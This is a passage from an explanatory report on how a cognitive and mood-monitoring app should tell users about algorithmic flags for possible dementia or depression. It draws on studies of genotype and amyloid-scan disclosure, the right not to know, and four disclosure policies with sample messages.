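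| Group | Ideas recalled immediately | Ideas recalled after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers who knew | 22.9 | 17.7 |
| Carriers who did not know | 31.9 | 28.1 |
| Non-carriers who knew | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| Non-carriers who did not know | 28.4 | 24.3 |

Carriers who knew their genotype recalled about ten fewer ideas after a delay than carriers who didn't, and they rated their memory lower on one of several scales. Those who knew may have expected to do badly and tried less hard. Knowing their genotype made no difference on a test of memory for a drawing.

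However, the researchers did not randomly assign who would know their genotype, and the two groups came partly from different studies. Non-carriers who knew their result also recalled slightly less than those who didn't, even though the result was good news, but that difference could be due to chance. If the differences in recruitment affected carriers and non-carriers equally, they would account for nearly 4 of the 10 ideas, leaving a gap of between 6 and 7.

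A randomised trial has since found a smaller effect. *The impact of knowledge of β‐amyloid PET scan result* (Karlawish, Harkins and colleagues, 2025) studied 315 healthy people aged 65 to 80 who had a close relative with Alzheimer's. Among the 84 with raised amyloid, those who learned their result did worse on four cognitive tests six weeks later, by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations per test. After six months the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Learning of a normal result had no effect.

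Among Black participants, the effect was about 0.5 standard deviations per test after six weeks and 0.4 after six months. Other participants showed no detectable effect. These estimates are very imprecise because the raised-amyloid group had only 84 people, but a company that sends alerts should check for the same pattern among its users.

The timing of a test may also matter. Menon, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) found in *Task Order Moderates the Effects of APOE Genotype Awareness on Digit Span* that knowing one's genotype had no overall effect on how well 196 older adults repeated strings of digits. In an exploratory analysis, carriers who knew their genotype did worse on the backward version when it came early in the session, soon after a reminder that the study was about their gene, and better when it came last. The early difference could be due to chance.

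This could create a feedback loop in software that quizzes people. Suppose a user with a score of 0.68 reads a worrying message and then gets one more question in ten wrong. Under Cogniscope's formula, the score falls to 0.64 and the software raises a flag, which appears to confirm the message even though the message helped cause it. A developer could reduce this risk by pausing the quizzes for a few weeks after any alert and arranging an independent memory test instead.

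Telling someone plainly that their memory is failing could lower their confidence. Neutral wording might weaken this effect, but it could lower their confidence just as much if it leads them to suspect the problem.

### What people do with the information

People who learn their risk of dementia often plan to act on it. The review *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* reports that carriers of the APOE ε4 risk variant were more likely than non-carriers to plan to buy long-term-care insurance. *Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline* reports that about two thirds of 42 patients with memory complaints at a clinic in Monza, Italy, were more motivated to change their lifestyle after hearing their results. Motivation did not depend on whether the news was good or bad, and only one patient wanted psychological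 support.

Good news can make people complacent. Golan Shekhtman, Beeri and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants*, questioned 199 healthy adults before and six months after they learned their brain scan results. HealthDay's *no negative psychological impact seen for disclosing a status* (2025) reports that after a normal result, scores fell on all the emotional measures, including anxiety but also motivation to reduce the risk of dementia. A monthly message that someone is "stable" might also make them complacent, on much weaker evidence than a brain scan.

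*Long-term impact of disclosing amyloid PET results to individuals* (van der Schaar, van der Flier and colleagues, 2026), the longest follow-up, reports interviews with 17 patients of an Amsterdam memory clinic three years after their scans. The ten with abnormal results recalled shock and fear, which mostly faded as they noticed no rapid decline. Nobody regretted learning the result. People had changed their priorities, spent more time with their families and prepared for needing care. But all 17 had chosen to know, and people who regretted it may have been less willing to be interviewed.

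Fourteen of the 17, including some with normal scans, said without being asked that they had considered assisted dying or suicide if they ever reached advanced dementia. They described this as a future option, not a present intention. Still, people connect news about dementia with the most serious decisions of their lives. A company that sends such news to 930 people without the disease needs to give each of them a quick way to find out that the news was wrong.

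### From a gene or a scan to an activity log

These findings carry over only partly to a flag based on typing or paused videos.

| | Gene or scan result | Flag from an activity log |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk, often many years ahead | A possible problem now |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the disease will develop | Whether anything is wrong at all |
| Frequency | Usually once | Perhaps every month |
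| Messenger | A trained person, after preparation | A notification on a phone |
| Recipient | A screened volunteer who asked | Anyone who uses the product |

Some of these differences should make a flag easier to bear. A person can't change a gene, but a good result on a memory test could largely relieve the worry caused by a false alarm within an hour. Other differences could make a flag harder to bear, because it suggests that decline may already have begun, and people who have noticed lapses may find that easy to believe. Kim, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional distress following amyloid PET result disclosure*, found more distress among people who already had cognitive symptoms, but *Tele‐Genetic Versus Onsite Counseling for APOE Disclosure* found no difference between people with MCI and healthy people who learned their genotype.

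The main limitation of this evidence is how volunteers entered the studies. Of the 301 people who took part in an introductory phone call for the first REVEAL trial, 139 dropped out or failed screening before group assignment. Those who stayed had almost 17 years of education on average, attended a 90-minute class and met a counsellor. Green and colleagues acknowledge that the results might have been different without counselling. A later REVEAL trial, described by Wood and colleagues, found that a short brochure could replace much of the preparation, but a counsellor still gave the results. The trials therefore support telling people their results in conversation, but provide little evidence about sending them by notification.

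They provide even less evidence about low mood. The first REVEAL trial excluded people with high scores for anxiety or depression, the people mood monitoring is meant to find. It also found that participants who were more distressed beforehand were more distressed afterwards. One advantage of a message about mood is that the person can often check it against how they feel, whereas someone told that their memory may be failing usually can't judge whether this is true.

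### The right not to know

Some people would rather not learn that they may develop dementia, and they can have good reasons. There may be no treatment that would help them, or they may know that they worry easily. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine recognises people's right to know their own health information and their right to decline it. In the study by Lineweaver and colleagues, 15 of the 89 people who could have learned their genotype chose not to.

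A company can't use the right not to know to defend Cogniscope's rule, because that right belongs to the person. Those 15 people knew that a result would exist and roughly what they could learn from it, and they declined it. A user who reads "pattern worth monitoring" hasn't made that decision. A company that makes it for them is withholding information, even if it means well.

Users have to choose whether to be told about a result before there is one. If a nurse phones only flagged users to ask whether they want to know, the call itself reveals that the software found something. The company should ask everyone at the start and send later reminders on a fixed schedule, whatever the software has found.

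A person's choice not to be told should also limit who else is told. A man who does not want to hear about his memory will probably guess that something is wrong if his daughter receives an alert and starts checking his bills. If he wants no result and has not asked a clinician to watch on his behalf, the simplest way to respect his wish is not to calculate the score.

Immediate danger may require exceptions. A person can decline weekly mood scores and still agree to be contacted if their searches suggest they are about to harm themselves. The company has to explain any such exception when the person makes the choice, because breaking a promise of silence would be worse than not making one.

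### Four policies and how they would read

A company can tell people nothing, use neutral wording, show the full result on request, or let each person choose at enrolment and change their mind later. The table gives a message for each policy. The reliability figures come from the earlier examples, and a real product would need its own.

| Policy | After a cognitive flag | After a low-mood flag |
|---|---|---|
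| Tell nothing | No message. The consent form said, "We will not give you individual results." | No message. Every user can always see, "If you feel low, you can talk to someone here." |
| Neutral wording | "You have answered more slowly since March. Poor sleep, a new device or a health problem can cause this. A check-up may help." | "You have been online later at night than usual for two weeks. How are you feeling? You can talk to someone now." |
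| Full result on request | To everyone, monthly: "Your memory result is ready. Open it if you want to." Inside: "We flagged you for possible dementia. About 38 of every 100 people we flag have it. A memory test can tell you more. Call our nurse to arrange one." | To everyone, weekly: "Your mood result is ready. Open it if you want to." Inside: "We flagged you for possible depression. About 23 of every 100 people we flag have it. You can answer nine questions or talk to someone now." |
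| Choice at enrolment | To those who chose to know: "You asked us to tell you about possible memory problems. We flagged one this month. Most people we flag do not have dementia. Our nurse can explain it today." To the others, every month: "You have chosen not to receive results. You can change this here." | To those who chose to know: "You asked us to tell you if you seemed to be getting low. This may be such a week. Would you like to contact the person you named?" To the others, every week: "You have chosen not to receive results. You can change this or find support here." |

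Telling people nothing makes sense in a study of an unproven score, provided that participants agreed to it and nobody else acts on their individual results. It spares them alarm over a result that may mean nothing, and it keeps the news from affecting their performance. But the dropout rate in the first REVEAL trial suggests that some will resent not being told. A product that told people nothing would deny them the benefit they were being monitored for. In the EU, the company would also normally have to give people their scores on request.

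Neutral wording is gentle and suits people who never expected a health result. The versions in the table are better than Cogniscope's phrases because they name the change, mention ordinary causes and suggest something to do. But they still don't disclose that the software has made a prediction. A company that uses them should add a link to the full result, which would make the policy disclosure on request.

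Providing the full result on request lets the person choose when to look. They can wait until a friend is there, or never open it. But people who are forgetful or depressed may not get round to opening a message, and someone with MCI may find the explanation hard to follow. The company should therefore offer a phone call alongside the text.

A choice at enrolment is the only one of the four policies that respects both people who want to know and people who don't. CLARiTI, a current study, offers a similar choice. Its brochure *Brain Amyloid Imaging PET Scan* (2025) helps participants decide whether to learn their scan results, suggests that they talk to family or doctors, and tells them that they can change their mind at any time. However, people are choosing for a situation they have not yet experienced. Someone who wants every result at 68 may dread them at 74, so the company should repeat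 the question whenever it renews consent.

For a product with a tested score, the best of the four options is to let people choose at enrolment what they will be told, and to give them the full result if they later ask for it. Neutral wording is still useful on the lock screen, where a colleague or a grandchild might read the message first. "You have a new message about your monitoring" protects the person's privacy without hiding anything from them, because they can tap it to read the explanation.

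All four policies need a further safeguard for low mood. Every user should be able to see, every day, how to reach a counsellor, so that someone the software has missed can find help without waiting for a message.
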